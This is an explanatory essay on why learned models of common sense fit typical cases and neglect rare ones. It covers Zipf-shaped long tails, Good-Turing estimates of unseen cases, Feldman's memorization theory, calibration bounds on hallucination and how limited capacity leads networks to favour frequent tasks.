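# Why learned models of common sense fit the typical case and neglect rare cases

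## What does it mean to fit the typical case and neglect rare ones?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people expect of almost everyone. For example, a car has to be present to be washed. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by Davis and Marcus, gives two more examples: you can't make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin. Researchers have wanted computers to have this knowledge since the earliest days of artificial intelligence, and one long-running approach was to write it down. In CYC, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, people encoded facts by hand, and its 2012 public release contained about two million of them.

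Most systems now learn from examples instead. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model's output fits the data better. The training data contains many ordinary situations and few or no unusual ones, and the model tends to answer questions about unusual situations as if they were ordinary. Barolo (2026) writes in *From Tokens To Agents* that, in general, a model's output overrepresents whatever its training data overrepresents, while things that are rare in the data remain rare in the output.

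Frequency alone doesn't fully explain why models get rare cases wrong. People also see far more birds that fly than birds that don't, yet few expect a penguin to fly. Other factors that may combine with frequency to cause these errors include too few examples, too little capacity in the model, gaps in what people write down, disagreement about the right answer, and later training that favours familiar replies.

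### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The penalty used in training is usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. If that word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the text.

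Log loss penalizes a model for exaggerating how common the usual case is. Suppose that after some phrase the usual word follows 95 times in 100 and another word follows the other 5 times. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a higher average loss, about 0.24. If earlier text shows which word is coming, a model that uses that clue does better than either. So in theory an ideal predictor handles rare cases such as penguins correctly. But the average weights each context by how often it occurs, so a context that occurs once in a million words has very little effect on the parameters.

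In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text (or images). Developers follow this with post-training, which shapes how the model responds to requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of post-training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people mark one of two responses as the better one, and training pushes the model towards it. Developers can also reward the model for succeeding at a task. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model for which automatic rules checked each answer's correctness and format. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, go through comparable stages.

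### The head and the tail

Sort the words of a text by how often they occur, and the counts fall steeply. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Zipf's law, which takes its name from the linguist George Zipf, is the rule of thumb that the item at rank $k$ occurs about $1/k$ times as often as the item at rank 1. It is the best-known example of a power law, a relation in which frequency falls as a fixed power of rank. With $N$ kinds of item, the probability of the kind at rank $k$ is

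$$p(k) = \frac{1}{k\,H_N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N},$$

where $H_N$ is there only to make the probabilities add up to 1.

With 10,000 kinds of situation, the formula implies that the most common kind accounts for about 10% of all cases and the top 100 kinds together for about 53%. The other 9,900 kinds share the remaining 47%, each with about 0.1% or less. The few kinds that make up most of the data are the head of the distribution, and the many kinds that each occur seldom are its tail. Any particular tail case is improbable, but there is nearly a 50% chance that the next case will come from the tail. Real text is messier than the formula, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the facts in web text follow roughly this shape, with a small share repeated very often and most appearing rarely.

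The boundary between head and tail is a choice. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents a thousand short driving scenarios, ranks types of scenario by frequency and defines the head as the most common types that together make up 80% of cases. Night driving therefore belongs to the tail, since 88% of the recordings were made in daytime. In the example with 10,000 kinds, the same rule would put about 1,400 kinds in the head and 8,600 in the tail. Badhe and colleagues add that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient for something to count as tail knowledge, and they sort the tail by subject into rare languages, cultures, specialisms and periods.

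### Three kinds of rare case

For working out why a model fails, it helps more to sort rare cases by what is unfamiliar about them.

One kind of rare case is a question about an obscure subject. An older test set includes the question of whether Barack Obama and François Mitterrand could have met while both were president. For *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) changed the question to whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. Both versions require the same common sense, which is to check whether the two terms of office overlap, but the dates needed for the second are much rarer in the training text. *CommonWhy* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about causes. It builds its popular and obscure versions from the same set of everyday rules, so that only the fame of the subject varies.

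An event can also be rare because the situation is unusual, even though every object in it may be familiar. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for such events in 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept some 30% of those, leaving roughly one mile in 3,000. The remaining events include a flock of birds and a falling scooter. This is a far stricter definition of rarity than one that includes all driving after dark.

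The remaining kind is the exception that reverses a default. A default is the answer that is right in the typical case and that a model gives unless something changes it. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) uses the stock example from logic. Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety presumably flies, but anyone who learns that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins do not fly, has to withdraw that conclusion. A single added detail can undo a conclusion drawn from defaults, whereas in ordinary deduction a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds more. Logicians call this property of deduction monotonicity. Whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road is a question about a default and its exception, because short distances favour walking but the car has to get there too.

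Penguins are familiar, and a model may contain every fact it needs about them and still answer as if they were typical birds. With Virginia Raggi, the model may instead lack the facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives some theoretical support for separating these two kinds of error. It distinguishes arbitrary facts, whose truth a model cannot determine from its training data, from systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala prove that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, but they find no such statistical necessity for systematic facts. A councillor's dates of office are arbitrary, while the conclusion that Tweety can't fly is much closer to systematic once the question has mentioned penguins.

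Unusual events probably fall between the other two kinds. A driving model may never have encountered a falling scooter, but it could in principle work out what to do from what it has learned about moving objects and braking distances. The kinds also overlap. Xu and colleagues point out that in an emergency a car may reasonably drive partly off the road, which is both an unusual event and an exception to a rule that almost always holds. Since the three kinds may have different causes, they may also need different remedies; looking up the dates, for example, would help with the councillors but not with the penguin.

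### The long-tail conjecture

Davis and Marcus count the long tail of rare cases among the main obstacles to automating common sense. They first illustrate it with phrases such as "moldy blueberry soda" and "gymnasts writing novels", which any reader understands at once but for which Google found no instances in June 2015. Such phrases are easy to find, and one book review they checked had at least eight three-word sequences that Google found nowhere else.

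From this they conjecture that long tails are pervasive in common sense, both in how often a fact appears in texts and in how often anyone needs it. Their example is a robot waiter at a party. A guest asks for a glass of wine, and the robot picks up a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot should not pour wine into that glass, but hardly any text mentions this, and the robot may need to know it only once in its working life. Parties produce many one-off situations, though, so a robot that could handle only the frequent ones would soon run into trouble.

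They use the same idea to explain a familiar pattern in AI research, in which a new line of work advances quickly to a mediocre level and then improves more and more slowly. The example of 10,000 kinds of situation shows how this could happen. A system that masters the 100 most common kinds handles 53% of cases. Mastering the next 100 adds only 7 percentage points. To handle 80% of cases, the system must master about 1,400 kinds, and to handle 95%, about 6,100.

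That calculation assumes that a system learns each kind separately, which Davis and Marcus themselves doubt an intelligent robot would do. In a footnote, they suggest that the robot would presumably not store a fact about cockroaches and wine, but would infer it when needed from more general knowledge about insects, dirt and what people are willing to drink. If so, the rarity of that particular fact matters much less, and the difficulty lies in acquiring the general knowledge and applying it. To the extent that learned models can build rare answers from common parts, the shape of the distribution need not cause the slowdown.

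Davis and Marcus offered this as a conjecture and did not try to measure either frequency. They also wrote before large language models, which have since learned far more everyday knowledge than any of the systems they reviewed. The question has therefore shifted from whether machines can acquire common sense at all to which rare cases they still get wrong, and why.

### Rare cases that outweigh the rest

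In the waiter's world, rare cases matter because there are so many of them. The computer scientist Hector Levesque pointed out a different danger in his 2017 book *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, which Nautilus excerpted. He calls a distribution long-tailed if some events are extremely rare individually but still significant overall, and he gives a deliberately extreme example.

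Suppose someone estimates the average of a trillion numbers by sampling them. The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1, which average 100. The estimate stays near 100 until about the thousandth draw, when a value of 1 million raises it to around 1,000. Values of that size keep appearing about once every thousand draws, and the estimate seems settled. Near the millionth draw, a value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, where it stays through a billion draws. Then a value of 100 trillion raises it to 100,000, which is the true average. Each new size of value is a thousand times rarer than the last but ten thousand times larger, so it adds ten times as much to the average. Someone who stopped at a billion draws would have had every reason to feel confident in an estimate that was ten times too low.

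Levesque then lets each number stand for the deaths that a new technology might cause in a year if it replaced something that kills 36,000 people a year. In 99.9% of simulated years, the technology kills fewer than 10,000 people. After a billion simulations, the average is 10,000, and adopting the technology looks like a good idea. One more simulation raises the average to 100,000. Everyday mistakes rarely have stakes that grow like this, so the example is better read as a warning about what sampling can miss than as a model of common sense. It applies to driving, though, where one mishandled scene in a million miles can matter more than all the scenes handled well.

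### What an average score hides

Most reports of a model's ability give a single figure, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Suppose that 95% of the questions concern common cases and 5% concern rare ones, and that a model gets 98% of the common ones right but only 40% of the rare ones. Its overall score is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.931 + 0.020 = 0.951,$$

or about 95%. A reader who sees only that number would hardly guess that the model fails on most rare cases, or that those cases, a twentieth of the test, produce about three fifths of its errors. A second model that answered every common question correctly and only 2% of the rare ones would get exactly the same score. Improvement is just as hard to see. Raising accuracy on rare cases from 40% to 60% would lift the total by a single point, and raising it on common cases from 98% to 99% would do almost as much.

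Badhe and colleagues call this problem "hidden stratification", a term from research on medical imaging. A system that reads scans can have high overall accuracy and still miss a rare but aggressive cancer every time. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, however serious, so it would not reveal failures in the kind of tail Levesque describes even if the test contained rare cases in the right proportion.

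The obvious remedy is to score common and rare cases separately, which Badhe and colleagues say industry leaderboards rarely do. This requires deciding beforehand which cases are rare and then collecting enough of them. In the example above, a test of 1,000 questions would contain only about 50 rare ones, so a measured accuracy of 40% could easily reflect a true accuracy of 30% or 50%.

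## Why does a limited sample leave rare cases unlearned?

Log loss penalizes a model for giving rare cases too little probability, so it doesn't explain on its own why models neglect them. If a model gives a word zero probability, its loss is infinite the first time the word appears. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if the training text contained no errors, a model that matched its distribution exactly would make none either, although matching it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

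Real models have limited data and limited capacity. The shortage of data is more basic, because any training set is a sample. However large it is, it contains some kinds of case only once and others not at all.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next item will be of a kind the training data never contained. In 1953, I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it that Alan Turing had devised. The estimate is the number of singletons, the kinds that occur exactly once, divided by the size of the sample, so it requires no knowledge of the unseen kinds.

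A birdwatcher might record ten birds: four sparrows, three pigeons, a wren, a kingfisher and a heron. Three of the ten birds are the only ones of their species on the list, so the Good-Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded.

To see why this works, think about the tenth bird. It is a singleton exactly when none of the other nine belongs to its species, which is to say when it was new to the list on arrival. The order of the birds makes no difference, so each of the ten has the same chance of being a singleton. The expected share of singletons among ten birds therefore equals the expected chance that the tenth is new. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the general form of this identity:

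$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y (1-p_y)^n .$$

Here $K_1(n+1)$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in $n+1$ draws, and $p_y$ is the probability of kind $y$. The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n$ draws, because each kind contributes its probability times the chance that it appears in none of the $n$ draws. If one species makes up half of all birds and five others a tenth each, the expected missing mass after nine birds is $0.5 \times 0.5^9 + 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.195. A list of ten birds will therefore contain 1.95 singletons on average. A single list of ten may be far from the average, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the estimate is accurate for large samples.

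In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of situation whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, the missing mass is about 18% after 10,000 draws. It falls to about 2% after 100,000 draws and to practically zero after a million. If the world contained a fixed number of kinds, more data would soon solve the problem.

Language seems to keep producing new cases even in very large samples. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the Good-Turing estimate to web text. After ten million samples of runs of three or more words, there was still a substantial chance that the next run would be new. If the number of kinds in the Zipf example grows in step with the sample, the missing mass falls only from 18% at 10,000 draws to about 15% at a million and 12% at a billion.

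However, a model does not necessarily get an unseen case wrong. Readers can understand a phrase such as "moldy blueberry soda" the first time they see it, and the missing mass (the total probability of cases absent from the sample) causes errors only where a model can't do something similar.

### What a single example is worth

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyses this situation for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, photographed close up, among leaves or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and the learning algorithm has no information beforehand about which are which. In the basic version of the analysis, the algorithm also can't reliably predict a subpopulation's category without at least one training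 example from it.

It is hard to decide what to do with singletons, the kinds that appear only once in the sample. In one of Feldman's examples, moderately rare kinds make up half the probability and extremely rare ones make up the other half. For a sample of 1,000, the example has 500 moderately rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 500,000 outliers, each with a probability of 1 in a million. On average, the sample will contain about 184 singletons from the moderately rare kinds and about 500 from the outliers. Learning the label of a moderately rare kind helps with one future case in 1,000, while learning the label of an outlier helps with one in a million.

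If the algorithm had the true frequencies, it could ignore the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. But all 684 examples have occurred exactly once, and nothing in the sample distinguishes the outliers from the useful examples. An algorithm that ignores all 684 has to guess on about 18% of future cases, which it could have got right. To avoid this, it has to learn the 500 outliers too.

Feldman's term for learning such labels is memorization, and he gives it a precise definition. For example number $i$ in a training set $S$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

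$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h'(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is a model trained on all of $S$ and $h'$ is a model trained on $S$ without example $i$. Training usually involves some randomness, which is why the definition uses probabilities. If models trained with a certain picture label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, its memorization score is 0.85. A typical picture of a sparrow scores close to zero, because the other sparrows are enough to teach the label.

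### The cost of ignoring singletons

Feldman's main theorem gives the price of failing to memorize. In the case of singletons it states that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the model gets wrong}],$$

where err is the expected error rate on new cases and opt is the lowest error rate that any algorithm could achieve with the same amount of data. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it occurred once in a sample of $n$:

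$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind and the averages run over the possible frequencies. The reasoning is simple. A model that gets a singleton's label wrong will also get future cases of that kind wrong, and $\tau_1$ is the share of future cases that this is likely to affect.

For a sample of 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. The rarest kind has a frequency of 0.09/50,000, so learning a singleton helps about five times as much, on average, as it would if singletons always came from the very end of the tail.

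With ten equally common labels, the best possible algorithm has an error rate of about 15%, because roughly 17% of new cases are of kinds missing from the training sample and a guess is wrong nine times in ten. Also guessing on the singletons adds about 7 percentage points ($0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$), for a total of 22%. With two labels, guesses are right half the time, so the best possible error rate is 8.5% and guessing on the singletons adds about 4 points.

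Most of that 22% comes from kinds the sample didn't contain, and memorizing more wouldn't reduce that part. For those cases, the best algorithm in Feldman's model gives the most probable label given everything else it has learned. His calculation uses equally common labels, but in everyday knowledge one label is usually much more common than the others. If 95% of bird species fly, the best answer about an unfamiliar bird is that it flies. This will be right for 95% of the species missing from the data and wrong for every flightless one. So an algorithm can make the best use of a limited sample and still answer unfamiliar cases with the default.

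How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring singletons depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the distribution has a gap around $1/n$, so that each kind is either common enough to appear several times or so rare that it will probably never come up again. Feldman proves that ignoring the singletons then loses almost no accuracy, even if there are many of them. The argument for learning singletons therefore applies specifically to long-tailed distributions, such as a Zipf distribution, which have no such gap and contain many kinds just rare enough to appear about once.

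The argument also applies to wrong labels. An algorithm can detect a mislabelled picture from a common subpopulation by comparing it with the others, but it has nothing to check the label against if the subpopulation appears only once. Learning the label is still the best policy as long as it is more likely to be right than any other.

### Evidence that memorizing helps

Some of the evidence comes from methods that prevent memorization. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect a model during training, to protect the people in the data. Feldman cites a comparison in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on images of house numbers. Another study he discusses found that the examples that models trained this way get wrong are mostly outliers or atypical.

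Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on images. They found that removing the memorized examples from the training data reduced accuracy considerably. They also found many pairs of similar, fairly unusual pictures, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Models trained without the first picture were much less accurate on the second.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran similar tests on language. Retraining a model without each example in turn would take too much computation, so they estimated the memorization scores mathematically. In a set of film reviews, the most memorized examples looked atypical. Positive phrases made up an average of 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23% across all negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. On all three tasks, removing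 the most memorized examples also reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones. The experiment supports the theory, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a modern chatbot, because the model was small and they adjusted only its last few layers.

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that current theories conflate valid but unusual examples with noise, even though memorizing the unusual examples improves fairness and memorizing noise harms privacy and robustness. Feldman would presumably answer that an algorithm often can't tell the two apart from a single example. But that holds only if the algorithm has nothing to go on except the number of examples. According to Li and colleagues, separately trained models agree more about genuine rare examples than about outliers, which would be another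 clue.

Memorized examples may also be useful outside their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine them to handle new cases.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Unlike a classifier, a language model produces whole statements, and the same shortage of data can lead it to produce false ones. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

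Kalai and Vempala had already given a statistical explanation for errors like this, which relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text.

Suppose the missing mass for birthdays is 20%, meaning that a fifth of the birthday statements in future text will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. It can't determine each person's correct date, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements, and about a fifth of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

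The missing mass is unknown, but the share of singletons estimates it. In the version that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025, the rate of false answers satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

Here $s$ is the share of singletons, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With 100 million training examples and a singleton share of 20%, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give false answers at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate only slightly above $s$, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

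Singletons matter because a large share of them is a sign that many other birthdays never appeared. A model may well recall a birthday it has seen once.

Training with log loss tends to produce at least the weak calibration that the theorem requires. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying all of a model's probabilities above a certain threshold by the same factor, then rescaling everything to add up to 1. They show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction would lower the loss, so training hasn't yet minimized it. Log loss thus favors models that keep some probability for things they haven't seen. This is right for prediction, but it leads to false statements when the model generates text.

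The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid all false answers by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system wouldn't be calibrated in the sense the bound requires.

### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions. The first three are that each document contains at most one fact, the training text contains no falsehoods, and far more possible statements are false than true. The fourth, which they call regularity, is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data.

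The assumption of error-free text favors the model, since real text contains mistakes that a model can repeat. The regularity assumption is more questionable. Kalai and Vempala use two forms of it, one about which unseen statements are true and the other about how often they are likely to occur. Without the second form, their guarantee weakens and eventually disappears as the training set grows. This left open the possibility that enough data could eliminate false statements.

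Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed that gap. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If this rate is above zero, the model almost certainly gives some probability to falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. The chance of an exception is at most $K/|U|$, where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of unseen statements. With a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, that chance is at most one in a million.

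The proof has two cases. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones because true ones are so scarce. If it concentrates the probability on a few, those few are almost certainly false, because under regularity the data gave no reason to favour them.

Dropping an assumption makes the new guarantee based on missing mass weaker by a factor of $K+1$. With a million truths, a missing mass of 20% guarantees only about one false statement in five million, which is of little practical interest. Where its assumptions are reasonable, the older bound still gives a more informative estimate of how often a model will be wrong. The innovation rate gives a much stronger result, since nearly all the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

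### Why rules are different

The regularity assumption, that no unseen fact is much more likely than average to be true, is reasonable for birthdays, because memorizing a million of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. It is a poor assumption for facts that follow a pattern. Kalai and Vempala use the example of what people had for lunch. If everyone chose at random, data about past lunches would not help a model guess an unrecorded one. But if many people eat the same thing every day, a model can learn their habits and make fewer mistakes about days it has no record of.

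A small missing mass doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kalai and Vempala note that language models often invented references to articles, even though most published articles appear in many places, such as reference lists, indexes and personal websites. Few should be singletons, so the bound gives no reason to expect many errors. The cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues found another error of this kind when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, a missing fact can't explain the difference.

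Many cases fall between birthdays and arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under regularity, a model can almost never produce a true statement it hasn't seen, which would make scientific discovery by language models impossible. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. The paper therefore adds a set of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Among the candidates it produces, a model can expect between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$ true statements for every false one. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model can expect one discovery for every falsehood.

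Much of common sense probably belongs in this middle region, including knowing what Davis and Marcus's robot waiter should do about the cockroach in the glass.

A network can memorize an exception to a rule only if the exception appears in its training data. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, use the example of English verbs. The past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but the past tense of "go" is "went", which a learner has to memorize. In their mathematical model, most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. They show that a network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and also memorize the random labels in its training data. "Go" is common enough to appear in the data, but a rare irregular verb might not, and the sensible guess is then to add "-ed".

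Missing data is an unlikely explanation for errors about penguins, since text about them often mentions that they can't fly.

### A language with known probabilities

Testing directly whether language models underestimate rare sentences requires knowing how probable those sentences really are, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun and colleagues therefore created an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from the web. The text it generated became the language to be learned, because they could calculate the exact probability of any sequence in it.

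Next they trained two versions of GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on a million sequences from this language. For each of 500,000 further sequences, they subtracted the log of the true probability from the log of the model's estimate. A negative result means the model underestimated the sequence's probability.

The models underestimated the probability of most test sequences. This alone isn't surprising, because the sequences came from the true distribution, and on such a sample the average shortfall is the model's excess log loss, which is above zero for any imperfect model. The shortfall also grew as the sequences became rarer, which is more informative. Long sequences tend to be rare, and small errors on individual words add up over their length, but the shortfall on long sequences was larger than this effect would produce.

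The researchers also tracked the errors of the medium-sized GPT-2 during training. On sequences it had trained on, the shortfall disappeared after about five passes through the data, for both rare and common sequences. On new sequences it never disappeared, and it stayed larger for the rare ones. The model evidently had enough capacity to learn the rare sequences in its sample, but it could not give the right probability to rare sequences outside that sample.

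LeBrun and colleagues trained a second set of models on fresh sequences in each round, up to a total of 30 million. With more data, the shortfall shrank at first and then levelled off for most of the distribution, which suggests that a small sample wasn't the only cause. The models' size or the training procedure may have limited them by then.

Since probabilities add up to 1, a shortfall on some sequences implies an excess on others. LeBrun and colleagues found no sign that the models overestimated the most common sequences. They then made up to 30 random changes to each test sequence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words or pieces of words. This produced 15 million altered sequences, most of them ill-formed. The model trained on 30 million sequences gave too much probability to the heavily altered ones and too little to rare but well-formed sentences.

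The lost probability went to nonsense, so the experiment gives no evidence that a limited sample makes a model exaggerate what is common. But the experiment measured the probability of whole sentences, not answers to questions. The question of whether an unfamiliar bird can fly has only a couple of sensible answers, and the usual one is the better guess. A model can therefore give the usual answer to a question even if it doesn't overestimate common sentences in general.

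LeBrun and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial language probably has less structure than English. They expected it to be easier to learn, because most of the models learning it were of the same type as the model that produced it. They saw the same pattern when they started from GPT-2 models pretrained on other text. But all these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the point at which extra data stops helping may be quite different for larger ones.

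### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the role of singletons by varying their share of the training data for n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The false share was only about half the singleton share, but this is consistent with the bound because the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased.

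Miao and Kearns then made their models less calibrated on purpose by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data. In some cases this halved the rate of false output. The bound allows this because it subtracts miscalibration from the share of singletons. But the change shifts probability towards statements in the data, which leaves less for true statements that the data omits.

Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked error. They counted an output as an error only if a person or a language model judged that it was not a possible review, so the result is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

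Uzunoglu and colleagues studied larger, open-weight language models on problems that have some structure. One task was to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. When the researchers raised the share of singletons (examples that appear only once) in the training data, the models found more of the correct answers. Greater variety in the data didn't account for the improvement, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. This suggests that singletons can help a model get unseen cases right in a domain with patterns to learn.

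## Why does training favour frequent patterns even when data are plentiful?

LeBrun and colleagues kept adding data, but the errors they measured mostly stopped shrinking, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain why models neglect rare cases. Limited capacity could produce this result, because a model of a given size can hold only so many distinct patterns. The order of learning also matters, since training tends to fill that capacity with common patterns first.

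Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a formula that fits the loss of many language models:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training data, $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to measurements. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave the size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at about 0.46, a model with a tenth as many parameters has a size term about 2.9 times as large, however long it trains. If a large model's loss is already below the lowest loss the small model can reach, more data will never bring the small model's loss down to the same level.

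This argument depends on the formula still holding when data are unlimited, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. It also does not identify which patterns the small model misses.

### Which features a small network keeps

Huang and colleagues studied this question in a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. The network compresses each input into a short list of numbers, whose length is the network's width, and computes the answer to every task from that list. Each task depends on a set of features, which are particular combinations of the inputs. A feature's strength is how much keeping it reduces the error on its task.

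Because the average loss counts each task in proportion to its frequency, keeping feature $j$ of task $k$ reduces the average loss by

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the task and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of the feature. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, as many as it has room for.

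Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.01. The utilities of the common task's features fall from 0.99 for the first to 0.0122 for the ninth and 0.0099 for the tenth. Nine of the common task's features therefore rank ahead of the rare task's best, so a network keeps nothing from the rare task unless it has room for at least ten features.

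A network with room for nine features removes about 94% of the error on the common task and none of the error on the rare one. If it replaced its ninth feature with the rare task's first, it would remove 61% of the rare task's error, and the remaining error on the common task would rise only from 6.4% to 7.1%. Most people who cared about both tasks would probably accept that trade. But the average loss would rise from 0.1206 to 0.1228, so training favours the network that ignores the rare task.

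This calculation depends only on the proportions, not on the amount of data. If the rare task made up 1 case in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the network would need room for 100 features before keeping the first rare one. If it made up 4% of cases, room for five would be enough.

How early a network learns a feature depends on the feature's strength as well as its task's frequency. When Huang and colleagues varied the complexity of the tasks, some networks learned a feature of the rarest task before weaker features of more common tasks. A complex task is hard to learn fully because it depends on many features of similar strength, each of which contributes only a little.

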